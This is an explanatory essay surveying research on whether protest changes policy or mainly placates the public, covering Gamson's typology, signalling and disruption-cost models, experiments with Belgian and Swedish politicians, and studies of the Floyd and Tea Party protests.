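# Do Protest and Advocacy Change Policy, or Mainly Placate the Public?

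## What would it mean for protest to work, or only to placate?

Protest is public collective action meant to press a demand, such as a march, a strike, a blockade or a hunger strike. It is one form of advocacy, which covers any organised attempt to influence policy, including lobbying, petitions and lawsuits. People have long disagreed about whether any of this changes what governments do. Campaigners point to votes for women, the end of legal segregation in the American South and much of labour law. Sceptics, some of them campaigners, answer that a march mostly lets people feel they have done something, and that officials often respond with a token gesture that is enough to end the protest.

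Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, counted 45 journal articles on the subject between 2001 and 2009 and still found scholars divided. Some hold that movements account for most important political change, while others hold that they rarely matter much compared with parties, institutions and other political actors. Studies of single movements usually do find an influence on policy. But most of them look at the largest movements, which are probably more likely than others to have had an influence, so they leave open how much movements matter in general.

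Protest works if it causes a change in policy that would otherwise have come later or not at all. It placates if, as the release-valve claim holds, the protest or the response to it lowers the pressure for change. Both can happen at once, as when a campaign wins a law and loses its members in the same month.

### What counts as a change in policy

A policy outcome is a change in a law, rule, budget or official decision, or in how officials carry it out. Attention and promises do not count. Many scholars use a looser standard. In *Protest and Democracy*, a 2019 collection on the worldwide protests of 2011, Arce and Rice include any effect that alters a movement's political environment. Such effects are worth studying, but believers and sceptics disagree about whether protest meets the strict standard. Hardly anyone denies that protest gets attention, but sceptics argue that it often achieves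 nothing more.

Amenta and colleagues divide lawmaking into four stages: setting the agenda, writing a bill, passing it, and implementing it. In the research they review, protest has the most influence on the agenda. In *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, Suh (2012) suggests this is because disruption is good at forcing attention to an issue, whereas success in the later stages tends to depend on negotiation and persuasion by people inside the institutions.

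The Equal Rights Amendment would have written equality of the sexes into the US Constitution. Feminist groups pushed it onto the agenda of Congress, which passed it by large majorities in 1972. But it also needed ratification by 38 states, and only 35 had ratified it when the deadline ran out in 1982. By the strict standard, the campaign produced no policy outcome. However, Suh, following the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, credits the campaign with strengthening the movement's organisations and helping its later work in legislatures and courts.

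Failure at the last stage, enforcement, is harder to see because the law has passed and newspapers have reported a victory. If nobody funds the inspectors, the law goes unenforced.

A movement can fail to get its plan passed while the people it represents still do rather well. In the 1930s the Townsend movement campaigned for a federal pension for the old, and Congress never passed its plan. But in 1935 the Roosevelt government enacted the Social Security Act, which provided old-age pensions and which Suh describes as a response to the cause the movement had taken up. Because of cases like this, many researchers now ask what a group's constituents gained, as well as whether the organisation got what it asked for.

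### Four ways to let off pressure

The claim that "protest is a release valve" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The sociologist Lewis Coser gave the safety-valve image its academic form in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956). Reworking an essay by Georg Simmel, Coser argued that societies maintain institutions through which people release hostility without attacking its source, so the relationship survives with its problems unresolved. Scholars of Chinese politics later used the image to explain why the state there tolerates some local protest. Applied to marches, the idea is that participants vent, feel satisfied, and then do less.

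To confirm the venting explanation, a researcher would have to find that people who marched went on to do less than similar people who did not, counting meetings, letters and donations as well as further marches. If the marchers do as much or more, the explanation is wrong for that campaign. A movement shrinking after a big demonstration is weak evidence, since people also stop because they are tired, frightened or busy. Finding similar people is hard because marchers are keener than their neighbours to begin with, so a careless comparison will make marching look energising whatever its effect. How officials behave may matter too. The *Introduction* to a special issue on movement outcomes (Uba and Romanos, 2016) summarises a Swedish study of protests against school closures, which linked later activism to how fairly the protesters thought politicians had treated them.

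A concession is anything an authority grants or promises in response to a demand, and it is symbolic when it changes no decision. In appeasement, the authority offers a promise or a small measure and the protest shrinks. Evidence of appeasement would be a fall in protest after the concession, larger than any fall in comparable places that got nothing, while the main demand remains unmet. The demand must be unmet because protesters also go home when they win. If protest holds steady or grows, the claim fails. Growth is plausible in theory, since the sociologist Doug McAdam, whom Suh cites, argued that success gives supporters a sense that acting together works, which brings more of them out.

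The American women's movement after 1920 is hard to classify as either success or placation. Women won the vote, a clear policy change, and the movement then declined for decades. Members who had wanted only the vote had achieved their goal, but for those who had wanted broader equality, the partial victory seems to have reduced the pressure for further change.

Substitution takes place among people who never protested. When the wider public sees that something is being done, it supports stronger measures less. The political scientist Murray Edelman made the classic case in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), which looked at American regulatory laws. Edelman argued that a well-publicised statute reassures a large, unorganised public, which stops watching. The organised interests under regulation go on bargaining over how officials apply the statute, and they keep most of the tangible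 benefits. In later research, Amenta and colleagues still count one-off symbolic benefits meant mainly to reassure voters or other bystanders among the gains a movement can win.

Substitution is the easiest of the four to test by experiment. A pollster tells a random half of the sample that the government has adopted a modest measure, then asks everyone whether they support a stronger one. Lower support in the informed half confirms substitution, at least in a survey. Equal or higher support counts against it, and support could well be higher, since a first step may persuade people that the problem is real. Such an experiment can't show whether the difference lasts or whether any legislator would notice it.

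Authorities channel protest when they allow or create outlets that keep complaints away from decision-making. For example, *What Works?* (Fuller, 2005) describes how American town governments set up permit systems for marches after the protests of the 1960s. These systems gave protesters a legal route through town but took away much of their power to disrupt it.

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in federal urban programmes, ranked forms of participation in "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969). The ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. On the fifth, "placation", officials put a few hand-picked poor residents on a public board, where the residents can speak but the majority can outvote them. On the sixth, partnership, citizens negotiate and share the power to decide.

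An outlet for complaints is a release valve only if complaints made through it change decisions less than they would have outside it. Equal employment laws in the United States plainly don't fit that description. They gave civil rights groups legal remedies and a federal agency to complain to, and Amenta and colleagues count both as new resources for the movement. Political parties are a more doubtful case. Arce and Rice report that strong party systems draw protest movements into working through them, which lowers the scale and intensity of protest. Whether that placates anyone depends on what the parties do in office.

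All four forms also depend on the assumption, seldom stated, that the pressure would have produced more if left alone. If an official would never have changed position, the campaign lost nothing when the pressure eased. Intent to placate isn't enough to show that a campaign lost anything, because a minister may set up a consultation in the hope of calming people down and calm nobody.

The release-valve claim is also easy to state in a form that nothing could refute. Proponents can say that a losing campaign let off steam, that officials bought off one that won a little, and that one that won a lot must have demanded something harmless. To make the claim testable, they have to say which version they mean, and what observation would count against it, before looking at how the campaign turned out.

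### Gamson's 53 groups

The best-known attempt to sort outcomes of this kind is *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) by the sociologist William Gamson. Gamson took a random sample of 53 groups from the hundreds that had challenged some authority in the United States between 1800 and 1945, many of them trade unions. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or in its aftermath (Giugni 1994, *The outcomes of social movements*). The answers combine into four outcomes, shown here with the number of groups Gamson placed in each.

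| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response (20) | Co-optation (5) |
| **Not accepted** | Pre-emption (6) | Collapse (22) |

In co-optation, the outcome closest to what people mean by placating, an authority recognises or consults a group without giving it what it asked for. In pre-emption, the authority gives the group what it asked for but still ignores the group itself. People often use "co-opted" more loosely. Arce and Rice write that Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign "co-opted" much of the agenda of Occupy Wall Street, the movement against economic inequality that had begun the year before. In Gamson's terms, this case leans towards pre-emption because a politician took over the message and left the group outside, though a campaign message is not yet an advantage for anyone.

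Twenty-six groups won new advantages, which is the 49 per cent that Fuller reports, with success defined as getting most or all of what the group had sought. Of the 25 groups that gained acceptance, only five won no new advantages. Recognition without substance, which sceptics warn of, was therefore the rarest result in the sample, and outright failure was the most common. This is somewhat encouraging for campaigners, but less than it seems, because Gamson recorded each group's final outcome and not how much pressure it lost before then. He would have classed a group that dissolved after a soothing promise as a collapse, along with groups that the police broke up.

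Successful groups tended to make a single demand, have a centralised organisation without factions, and offer benefits only to their members. Groups that wanted to replace their opponents, not just win concessions from them, mostly lost. Gamson published his whole dataset, so others could reanalyse it. In 1980, Jack Goldstone did so and found that organisation and tactics made no difference to when a group succeeded, pointing instead to nationwide crises. Giugni calls this reanalysis the strongest threat to Gamson's results. A 1992 reanalysis by Frey and colleagues again found that having factions and trying to displace an opponent hurt a group's chances, so those two findings have held up better than most.

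A more basic objection concerns what Gamson counted as success. As Giugni describes the scheme, acceptance was one of its two kinds of success, so a group could succeed by gaining its opponents' recognition even if it never won a policy goal. Under the strict definition of a policy outcome, the five co-opted groups achieved none. The other kind of success, advantages, is also a weak measure, because a constituency may get what it wanted for reasons unrelated to the group that campaigned for it.

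### Why cause is hard to establish

Protests tend to come when public opinion is already shifting, when allies have just taken office or when a scandal has put the issue in the news, and any of these might have changed the policy without the protest. In *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb lists interest groups, public opinion, mass media and political parties among the other forces acting on the same decisions. Uba and Romanos note that it is hard to show what would have happened without a movement by studying that movement alone.

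Suh describes a study in which Sarah Soule and colleagues used figures for 1956 to 1979 to test the usual argument that the American women's movement had increased legislative support for women's issues. The two were correlated, but the link was spurious, because more women were taking paid work, which had both fed the movement and improved women's position.

Three research designs try to get round this.

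An event study compares measurements before and after a dated event to see whether the trend changed. Suppose support for a bill stands at 40, 42 and 44 per cent in the three months before a march, and 46 per cent the month after. (These figures, and those below, are invented.) A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the two-point rise to the march, but an event study would show no effect, since support was already rising by two points a month. If a scandal broke in the same week as the march, an event study could not separate the effects of the two.

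A difference-in-differences comparison adds places where nothing happened. Say that support rises from 44 to 50 per cent in a town with a march, and from 40 to 44 per cent in a town without one. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(50 − 44) − (44 − 40) = 2 points

The towns may start at different levels of support, but the comparison assumes that support would have changed by the same amount in both without the march. Statisticians call this assumption parallel trends. Organisers can easily break it by choosing towns where support is growing fastest, so careful researchers check whether support in the two towns moved together in earlier months. If people in the town without a march watched it on television and changed their minds, the comparison will understate the march's effect.

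A natural experiment relies on a chance event for the random assignment that a researcher would carry out in a laboratory. Studies of protest most often use rain. When organisers call marches in hundreds of towns for the same day, rain keeps people at home in some towns and not in others, for reasons unconnected with local politics. Wet regions may differ politically from dry ones, so researchers compare towns where it rained with towns that had the same chance of rain but stayed dry. If dry towns average 2,000 marchers and rainy towns 1,000, and a sympathetic candidate later does one percentage point better in the dry towns, the estimated effect is one point for each extra thousand marchers.

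That conclusion holds only if the rain affected the vote solely through the march. It also concerns marchers who stay home when it rains, and it is about the effect of a larger march compared with a smaller one, rather than with no march.

The same tools can test the release-valve claim. A difference-in-differences study can test for appeasement by comparing how the number of protests changed in places that received a concession and in places that did not. But these tools need many comparable places, and a single national law offers only one. For such laws, researchers instead use process tracing, following a decision step by step through documents, dates and interviews to see who changed position, when, and under what pressure.

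## Why would an official give in to a protest?

An official who gives in to a protest has usually changed their mind about what the public wants, how much disruption holding out will bring, or whether they will keep their seat. Scholars therefore treat protest as information, as disruption and as an electoral threat. Most protests are all three to some degree, but a protest can be strong on one count and weak on the others. The difference matters for the release-valve claim because an official who mainly wants the streets quiet again has more reason to make an empty promise than one who has just learned that voters care.

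### Protest as information

Officials are often unsure how much voters care about an issue. Telling a pollster "I care a lot" takes no effort, whereas a marcher gives up an afternoon, pays a train fare and sometimes risks arrest. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann used this difference in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993) to build a formal model of what a leader can learn from a crowd. The model starts from the free-rider problem. One extra marcher hardly affects the result, and people who stay at home share in any victory, so a self-interested person seems to have little reason to go. Lohmann showed that some will go anyway, and that a rational leader can learn from how many do.

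The leader can learn about a policy from only some of the marchers. Some extremists march whatever they privately know about the policy, because they want to push the leader their way. Other extremists stay home, hoping the leader will decide in ignorance. Moderates who barely care which policy wins also stay home, because marching isn't worth the trouble. Activist moderates march only when what they know gives them a reason to. The leader therefore estimates how many extremists are in the crowd, subtracts them, and changes the policy if the remainder passes some threshold.

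Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 3,000 activist moderates. If 10,000 people march but the leader recognises 8,000 as regular protesters, only 2,000 count and the policy stays. A smaller march of 5,000 with 1,000 regulars changes the policy because it includes 4,000 people the leader did not expect to see.

The size of the surprise can be worked out with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Say an official thinks it 20 per cent likely that voters care strongly about an issue. A large march is three times as likely if they do care, happening 60 per cent of the time if they care and 20 per cent of the time if they don't. Out of 100 such situations, voters care in 20, and 12 of those produce a large march. They don't care in the other 80, and 16 of those produce one as well. So of the 28 large marches, 12 come from voters who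 care:

12 ÷ (12 + 16) = 43 per cent

The march has doubled the official's estimate, but it is still no higher than 50 per cent. An official willing to act at 40 per cent would now give in, while one who wants to be more than half sure would wait.

Now suppose the march is an annual one that unions hold whatever the mood, and that it draws a large crowd 90 per cent of the time if voters care and 75 per cent of the time if they don't. The same calculation gives 18 ÷ (18 + 60), or 23 per cent, so the official has learned almost nothing. A poor turnout would be more informative, since it would cut the estimate to 9 per cent. Lohmann (1995), in *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures*, makes the related point that people who abstain also inform the policymaker. An online petition that takes ten seconds to sign has the same weakness as the annual march, because it would attract many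 signatures whether or not voters care. The American permit systems that Fuller describes may have made marches less informative in the same way, since they made them safer and more predictable.

Some evidence suggests that governments do discount protests they can see coming. In *Friday on my mind*, Butcher and Pinckney (2022) studied mainly Muslim countries, where Friday prayers make it easier to start a protest by bringing people together. In 14 such countries between 1990 and 2012, nonviolent protests averaged about 16,000 people on Fridays and 7,800 on other days. In the raw data, larger protests won slightly more concessions. But people also join protests that look likely to succeed, so Butcher and Pinckney isolated the extra turnout that Fridays produce, which is unrelated to the chances of success. With this method, going from about 100 protesters to about 12,000 lowered the chance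 of a concession by 9.5 percentage points. In a second dataset, covering 34 countries, going from about 1,270 to 27,000 lowered it by 17 points.

The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. Governments made concessions on only about 3 per cent of protest days in the first dataset and 14 per cent in the second, and a 3 per cent chance cannot fall by 9.5 points. Friday protests were also deadlier and involved Islamic groups more often. Butcher and Pinckney adjusted for both differences, but the second result weakened when they took account of the Islamic groups. They read the pattern as a sign that governments respond more to crowds they don't expect, and they expect crowds on Fridays. However, they accept that they cannot fully separate this explanation from one based on disruption.

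They compare two uprisings in 2011. Bahrain's protests were among the largest ever seen relative to population, but the protesters came mostly from the excluded Shia majority, so the Sunni-dominated government learned little from them and made no concessions. Tunisia's crowds were much smaller, at most tens of thousands in the capital, but they included labour unions, women's organisations, youth groups and religious parties, and the president fled. In the preprint *Unsurprising Protests*, Johansen (2025) extends the argument to institutions, arguing that autocracies with seemingly democratic institutions can wait out larger protests because they learn the opposition's size and preferences in advance.

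### Protest as a cost

An official who learns nothing from a protest may still want it to stop. Joseph Luders, in a 2010 book on the American civil rights movement that Turner and De Fazio discuss, argued that a movement's success depends predictably on how its targets see two costs. The disruption cost is the harm a protest does to an authority while it lasts, and the concession cost is what the authority would lose by granting the demand. In the simplest version, the authority gives in when it expects further disruption to harm it more than granting the demand would.

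Suppose residents block a bus depot until the city restores a route. The blockade costs the city $50,000 a day, and restoring the route would cost $350,000. The mayor thinks the blockade is equally likely to collapse after two days or last ten. That averages six days, or $300,000, which is less than the route would cost, so the mayor waits. When the residents are still there on the third morning, the mayor expects eight more days, or $400,000, and restores the route. The $100,000 already lost doesn't affect the decision. The mayor gives in because the residents have shown they can hold out, so even in this case part of the protest's effect comes from the information it provides.

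The residents could also have won on the first day by asking for half the route at $175,000. But the mayor has other choices. If sending in the police would cost $100,000, including the political damage, that is cheaper than waiting or giving in. Promising a review is cheaper still if it would send the residents home. An official who only wants quiet will choose the cheapest option that works, so appeasement is a natural result of the cost mechanism. Whether promises do send people home is a separate question.

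Klein and Regan (2018), in *Dynamics of Political Protests*, tested the two-cost idea on 10,133 protests in 161 countries between 1990 and 2014. They scored disruption cost from 1 to 9 by a protest's size, length and location. In a summary of the study, they explain that a one-day protest by 75 people in a major city scores low, while a three-day protest by 12,000 in the capital scores high. They scored concession cost from 1 to 5 by what protesters demanded, whether they had demanded it before, and whether they used violence. A pay claim by government workers has a low concession cost, while a call for the president to resign has close to the highest.

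The table gives the share of protests that, on their estimates, would end in each response.

| | Government accommodates | Government beats, shoots or kills protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Low concession cost | 11% | 2.5% |
| High concession cost | 2.5% | 29% |
| Low disruption cost | 3% | 10% |
| High disruption cost | 17% | 10% |
| Both costs high | 6% | 34% |

When a protest caused little disruption and its demands posed little threat to the government, governments ignored it 75 per cent of the time. Disruption made accommodation more than five times as likely, without making state violence more common. But even the most disruptive protests won some accommodation only about one time in six. When the demand threatened the government's survival, disruption was much more likely to bring out soldiers than to win a concession.

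These figures do not prove that disruption works. Size, length and location also make a protest informative, so a government that gives way to 12,000 people in its capital may be reacting to the lost business or to what it has learned about its own support. Violence by protesters raises the concession cost in this scoring, although it does not make a demand more expensive to grant. Some of the state violence in the table may be a response to protesters' violence. The study also compares protests that differ in many other ways, and it is open to Butcher and Pinckney's objection that crowds grow when people sense that a government is about to yield.

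Two cases show how the costs can push a government toward different responses. In Iran, protests over prices and corruption broke out on 28 December 2017. Klein and Regan scored each day and found that the state began with arrests, then added beatings. It started shooting on the third day, when protesters were calling for both the supreme leader and the president to resign, and killed protesters over the next few days. When both costs fell on 3 January, it went back to dispersing crowds. In Hong Kong in 2019, millions marched and protesters shut down the airport, but their five main demands did not include the chief executive's resignation. Klein argues that the government withdrew its bill allowing extradition to mainland China because disruption was high and the demands were moderate. Klein was writing after the withdrawal, though, and it is easier to explain an event than to predict it.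 The withdrawal was still a real change in policy, but it did not end the protests.

### Protest as an electoral threat

Elected officials also have to think about the next election. In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) draw on older work in political science to argue that politicians worry most about dormant public opinion. Most voters ignore most issues, but a march can put an issue in the news, and voters who had never thought about it may then hold it against whoever is in office. The politician only has to believe that voters might do this, whether or not they really would.

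Electoral pressure differs from information because its effect depends on whose votes are at stake. An official can be certain that 10,000 marchers care deeply and still do nothing if none of them would ever have voted for the official's party. Protesters can also try to influence other voters instead of the official. *A Theory of Civil Disobedience* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2015) models protest planners who choose tactics to influence voters through both the size of the unrest and the response it provokes, so a heavy-handed reaction can help the protesters.

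Swedish municipal politicians who proposed unpopular school closures lost votes at the next election even though they withdrew the proposals, according to *Demonstrations can bring political results*, the University of Gothenburg's summary of a dissertation by the political scientist Elena Leuschner. They might have lost more by going ahead. But if backing down doesn't win the votes back, an official does best never to propose the closure. In that case the threat of protest changes policy without anyone protesting, and studies that start from protests will miss the effect.

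### What politicians tell researchers

Wouters and Walgrave ran an experiment to separate the effect of a protest from everything else that reaches a politician. Between March and May 2015 they visited 269 Belgian national and regional politicians, including 12 ministers, in their offices. That was 65 per cent of those they contacted, a very high rate for such busy people. Each politician watched two invented television news reports, about a minute long, on a demonstration in Brussels for a fairer and faster asylum procedure.

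The researchers randomly varied the reports to test the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that protesters impress the powerful by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. The marchers numbered either about 500 or more than 5,000, and they either had a single message or mixed asylum with calls for peace in Syria. Either they were all calm or some of them broke shop windows, and they either had or had not planned another demonstration. After each clip, the politicians answered questions on scales from 0 to 10 about how salient the issue was to them, whether they agreed with the demonstrators, and whether they would consider a public statement or a formal step such as a parliamentary question.

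A larger crowd raised salience, agreement and intended action by between 0.28 and 0.44 points, and a single message did about as much. Calm behaviour raised agreement by 0.38 points but had no clear effect on salience or intended action. Plans for further protest had no clear effect on any of the three. When a protest had all four features, average agreement was 6.4, compared with 5.3 when it had none, and intended action was 5.3, compared with 4.2.

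Politicians' existing beliefs mattered far more than the strength of the protest. In the model, the most sympathetic type of politician scored 8.6 on agreement and the opposite type 2.4, a gap almost six times as large as the one between the strongest and weakest protest. Wouters and Walgrave found no sign that the protest moved one side more than the other. A strong march therefore seems to move all politicians slightly, which can change the position only of those already close to the point between opposing and supporting. Every politician in the experiment saw a protest, so it compares strong marches with weak ones and doesn't measure the effect of marching itself.

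Leuschner (2024) tested a wider range of reactions in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*, since a politician who listens to protesters can also call the police on them. In the experiment, 1,003 local politicians in Flanders and Brussels each read one short description of a housing protest in their own municipality. The protest had either 10 or 500 people. Either they chanted peacefully, or some of them squatted in an empty house and disturbed the neighbours. The protesters asked the politician either to turn a vacant office into affordable housing or, more vaguely, to solve the housing crisis. The politicians then rated how likely they were to listen, meet the protesters, raise the matter in their party, avoid a hasty response, ask for police to secure the site, or want arrests.

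Peaceful protest raised the average of the three responsive reactions by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale. It had a much larger effect on the wish for police at the site, which fell by 0.96 points. Making the demand specific had no clear effect. The larger crowd made politicians 0.20 points more likely to take the issue to their party and 0.18 points less likely to put off responding. It did not make them more likely to listen or meet, and it made them want more police.

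Size mattered less here than in the earlier experiment. A crowd of 500 is large for a small town but not for a country, and local politicians may have thought it impractical to meet so many people. The wording may also explain the difference. The Brussels news reports described the large crowd as much bigger than expected and the small one as much smaller, while Leuschner gave only the number. So Wouters and Walgrave may have measured the effect of surprise as much as of size, which would fit Lohmann's model.

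Leuschner also asked the politicians to guess what share of the protesters were their own voters. The average guess was 33 per cent for the peaceful protest and 25 per cent for the disruptive one. Left-wing politicians, who guessed similar shares for both, were as willing to listen to squatters as to peaceful marchers. This would fit with politicians responding to an electoral threat, but they guessed after choosing their reactions, so some may have been justifying their choice. In another experiment, Leuschner (2024) showed 1,124 Swedish local politicians protests over school budgets, varying who was protesting and what they wanted. Politicians were most willing to respond when they already agreed with the demand, and it made little difference whether the protesters resembled them. That looks more like politicians helping protesters they agree with than giving in.

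None of these experiments compared answers with later votes. Considering a tweet or a meeting commits a politician to much less than voting for a bill does, and Wouters and Walgrave note that politicians are especially prone to say one thing and do another. Politicians also know they are supposed to listen, so they may exaggerate their responsiveness. Leuschner's respondents averaged 5.3 out of 7 for responsiveness across all the protests, including small and disruptive ones, which is probably more than real protesters would see. Random assignment removes this problem if politicians exaggerate equally for every protest, but not if they feel obliged to disapprove of squatters on a questionnaire when they would deal with them in practice.

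Party discipline is another obstacle, since it limits how freely Belgian politicians can vote. The experiments could also understate the effect of protest, because a real campaign lasts longer than a minute of film and politicians' views on most issues are less fixed than their views on asylum. *Location matters* (2024) cites studies in which protests changed what politicians said in public, which is better evidence than a stated intention but doesn't show that they acted differently. Politicians' answers in the experiments are a fair guide to which protests they notice and warm to, but measuring how many votes a protest changes requires voting records.

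## Do protests change what people think and how they vote?

Most of the recent waves of protest in the United States drew a burst of attention online but changed very little else. The economists Gethin and Pons (2024) reached this conclusion in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* by studying every large wave between 2017 and 2022 for which they could find opinion data. Most earlier researchers had studied a single famous movement.

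They took their record of protests from the Crowd Counting Consortium, which logged about 110,000 marches, strikes and similar events in that period. They sorted the events by topic and looked for sudden jumps, which gave them 14 waves, all with liberal aims. These included four Women's Marches, the March for Our Lives in favour of gun control, a climate strike, and the Black Lives Matter protests that began in May 2020 after police killed George Floyd.

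The study measured attention by counting tweets and Google searches on each protest wave's subject, and measured opinion with three surveys. The most detailed, Nationscape, interviewed about 1,000 adults a day from July 2019 to January 2021, so it could detect a change within weeks of a march, but it covered only five of the waves. The yearly Cooperative Election Study covered ten. A Gallup poll, run in most months, asked people to name the country's most important problems.

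Gethin and Pons ran a nationwide event study. Because a shocking event can both start a protest and change minds, they repeated the study on six protests that organisers had planned months ahead: the March for Science, the Climate Strike and the four Women's Marches. They also compared counties with and without protests in a difference-in-differences analysis, which misses any effect that television spread evenly across the country.

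### Two weeks of attention

Tweets and searches about the issue rose sharply on the day a wave of protests began and returned to normal within about two weeks. More people also named the issue as one of the country's top problems, an increase that took three or four months to fade. After the planned protests, that increase was about a third as large and lasted only a month. Counties with protests showed no clear increase compared with counties without them.

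Opinions on policy moved less. Across Nationscape's waves, the share of liberal answers rose by 0.8 percentage points nationally, but it didn't rise after the planned protests. Counties with a protest changed no differently from the rest, and the data rule out a gap of more than one point. Over six months, the share of people who would consider voting for Donald Trump changed by 0.1 points more in protest counties than elsewhere, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points.

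The Floyd protests were the exception. After they began, liberal answers on racial issues rose by 4 points nationally, and the share of people willing to vote for Trump fell by 2 to 3 points. More people also said they intended to vote. The table compares these protests with some of the other waves.

| Wave | Protesters in the first two weeks | Counties with a protest | Consistent effect on attitudes |
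|---|---|---|---|
| Women's March, January 2017 | 4.2 million | 527 | No |
| March for Our Lives, March 2018 | 3.2 million | 1,018 | No |
| Women's March, January 2018 | 2.3 million | 379 | No |
| George Floyd protests, from May 2020 | 2.0 million | 1,381 | Yes |
| Climate Strike, September 2019 | 0.4 million | 630 | No |

The crowd figures are minimums, because more than half of the events have no attendance estimate. Even so, size clearly doesn't explain why the Floyd protests were the exception. Three larger waves had no consistent effect, and the March for Our Lives involved almost exactly as many separate protests as the Floyd wave. Gethin and Pons suggest that intense media coverage may have made the difference.

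The evidence on the three largest marches is more limited than it seems, however. All three took place before Nationscape began, so the only test of their effect on policy views compares counties in the yearly survey. That comparison would miss any change in opinion that the 2017 Women's March caused equally in every county. The national results for planned protests come from the Climate Strike and the two smallest Women's Marches, one of which drew about 26,000 people. The evidence therefore supports the claim that marches don't change opinion where they happen more strongly than the claim that they don't change it at all.

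*The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024), a revised version of the paper, added official election results and data on what politicians did, including the policies they proposed and adopted. Protests still generated a lot of internet activity but had minimal effects on everything else. The Floyd protests were again an exception, raising both support for the Democratic Party and legislative activity on racial issues. Legislative activity does not always change policy, though, because it includes bills that die in committee.

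Gethin and Pons take the Floyd result as a sign that rule-breaking protests have more impact than orderly ones. One wave out of fourteen is weak evidence for this, especially since it also differed from the others in its trigger and news coverage. Gethin and Pons found little sign of political backlash except when protests turned violent.

### Did the protests of 2020 change minds?

It isn't certain that the Floyd protests themselves caused the shift that followed. *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence*, by Tyler Reny and Benjamin Newman (2021), found a large nationwide rise in liberal racial attitudes after Floyd's death. But Gethin and Pons report that this rise was no larger in areas with more protest. In their own county comparison, liberal answers rose by 1 or 2 points more in counties with a protest, but the difference was statistically clear in only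 one of the two surveys and disappeared when they allowed for the counties' past voting, racial make-up and education.

One explanation is that the killing and its news coverage changed minds and would have done so without any marches. Another is that the marches changed minds everywhere at once, because people in counties without a protest saw them on the news. A county comparison would look the same in both cases, and a national before-and-after comparison can't tell them apart because the killing and the first protests came within days of each other. Gethin and Pons acknowledge they cannot rule out the first explanation.

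The effects of the protests and of Floyd's death may also be hard to separate. Without the protests, his death might have stayed in the news for only a few days, as many other police killings have. If so, the protests mattered because they kept his death in the news, even though the news of it was what changed people's minds. Neither paper tests this.

### The Tea Party and the rain

The strongest evidence that a protest can change how people vote comes from the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending that grew rapidly in early 2009. On 15 April that year, the federal tax filing deadline, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended more than 500 rallies. Comparing places with large and small rallies would reveal little about the rallies' effects, because conservative places probably had both larger rallies and more Republican voters.

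Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter*, used rain as a natural experiment, since it kept people away from some rallies for reasons unrelated to politics. Of the 2,758 counties they studied, 588 had at least a tenth of an inch of rain on the day of the rallies. They compared these with dry counties that had a similar chance of rain, based on past Aprils. The two groups had voted much the same way in 2006 and 2008, as expected if chance determined which counties got rain.

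On average, 0.16 per cent of a county's population attended a rally, and rain cut attendance by about half. In dry counties the share attending was 0.082 percentage points higher than in rainy ones. In the elections to the House of Representatives in November 2010, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 points higher in the dry counties. Dividing the second gap by the first gives the number of extra Republican votes for each extra protester:

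1.04 ÷ 0.082 = 12.7

Using unrounded figures, Madestam and colleagues estimate that each protester added 12.6 Republican votes, with a wide plausible range of roughly 4 to 21. They also estimate that the rallies added between 3.2 and 5.8 million Republican votes nationally, but warn that any national total depends on several assumptions. Their national estimate works out at about seven votes per protester, which doesn't match their main estimate.

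Madestam and colleagues explain how one person at a rally could produce a dozen votes by the local organising that followed. Activists who had never met got to know each other at the rallies and went on to set up local groups, which recruited, raised money and got people to vote. Dry counties later had about 13 per cent more local Tea Party organisers than rainy ones, and their 2010 rallies were about twice as large. If the venting claim were right, places with larger rallies in 2009 should have had less appetite for protest a year later.

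Democratic votes hardly changed, which suggests that the rallies mostly brought out conservatives who would otherwise have stayed at home. But some people's opinions seem to have shifted as well. In a survey of about 1,100 people shortly before the election, strong support for the Tea Party, which averaged 12 per cent, was 5.7 points higher in dry districts than in rainy ones. Opposition to higher taxes on incomes above $250,000 was also 5.8 points higher in dry districts.

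The rallies also affected how representatives voted. The American Conservative Union, a lobbying group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way on selected bills. Members from dry districts scored 1.9 to 2.8 points higher in 2009 than those from rainy ones, and 3.2 to 4.3 points higher in 2010. With 24 votes counted in 2010, that comes to about one extra conservative vote per member. Many of those bills would have passed or failed anyway, so the extra votes don't by themselves show a change in policy. Voting records are still firmer evidence than the Belgian politicians' answers to questionnaires.

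Democratic members were also 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire if their district had stayed dry. Only 4.7 per cent of Democrats retired, so the direction of that result is more believable than its size.

Madestam and colleagues argue that Lohmann's account of protest as information can't fully explain these results. What voters want doesn't depend on whether it rained, so an official who was learning from the size of the crowd should have allowed for the weather. Any mistake should also have faded as better information came in, but the effect on representatives' votes did not shrink. The argument is good if politicians do correct for rain. But a representative who saw a large crowd, and then a busy local group writing letters for a year, might never have thought about the weather.

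Rain may have affected the vote through more than attendance. It could have dampened the mood of those who came, and newspapers ran 20 to 25 per cent fewer Tea Party articles in rainy areas that week. Some of the 12 votes attributed to each extra protester may therefore be due to press coverage instead. In that case, the comparison between dry and rainy counties is still valid, but it measures the combined effect of more people, more enthusiasm and more press.

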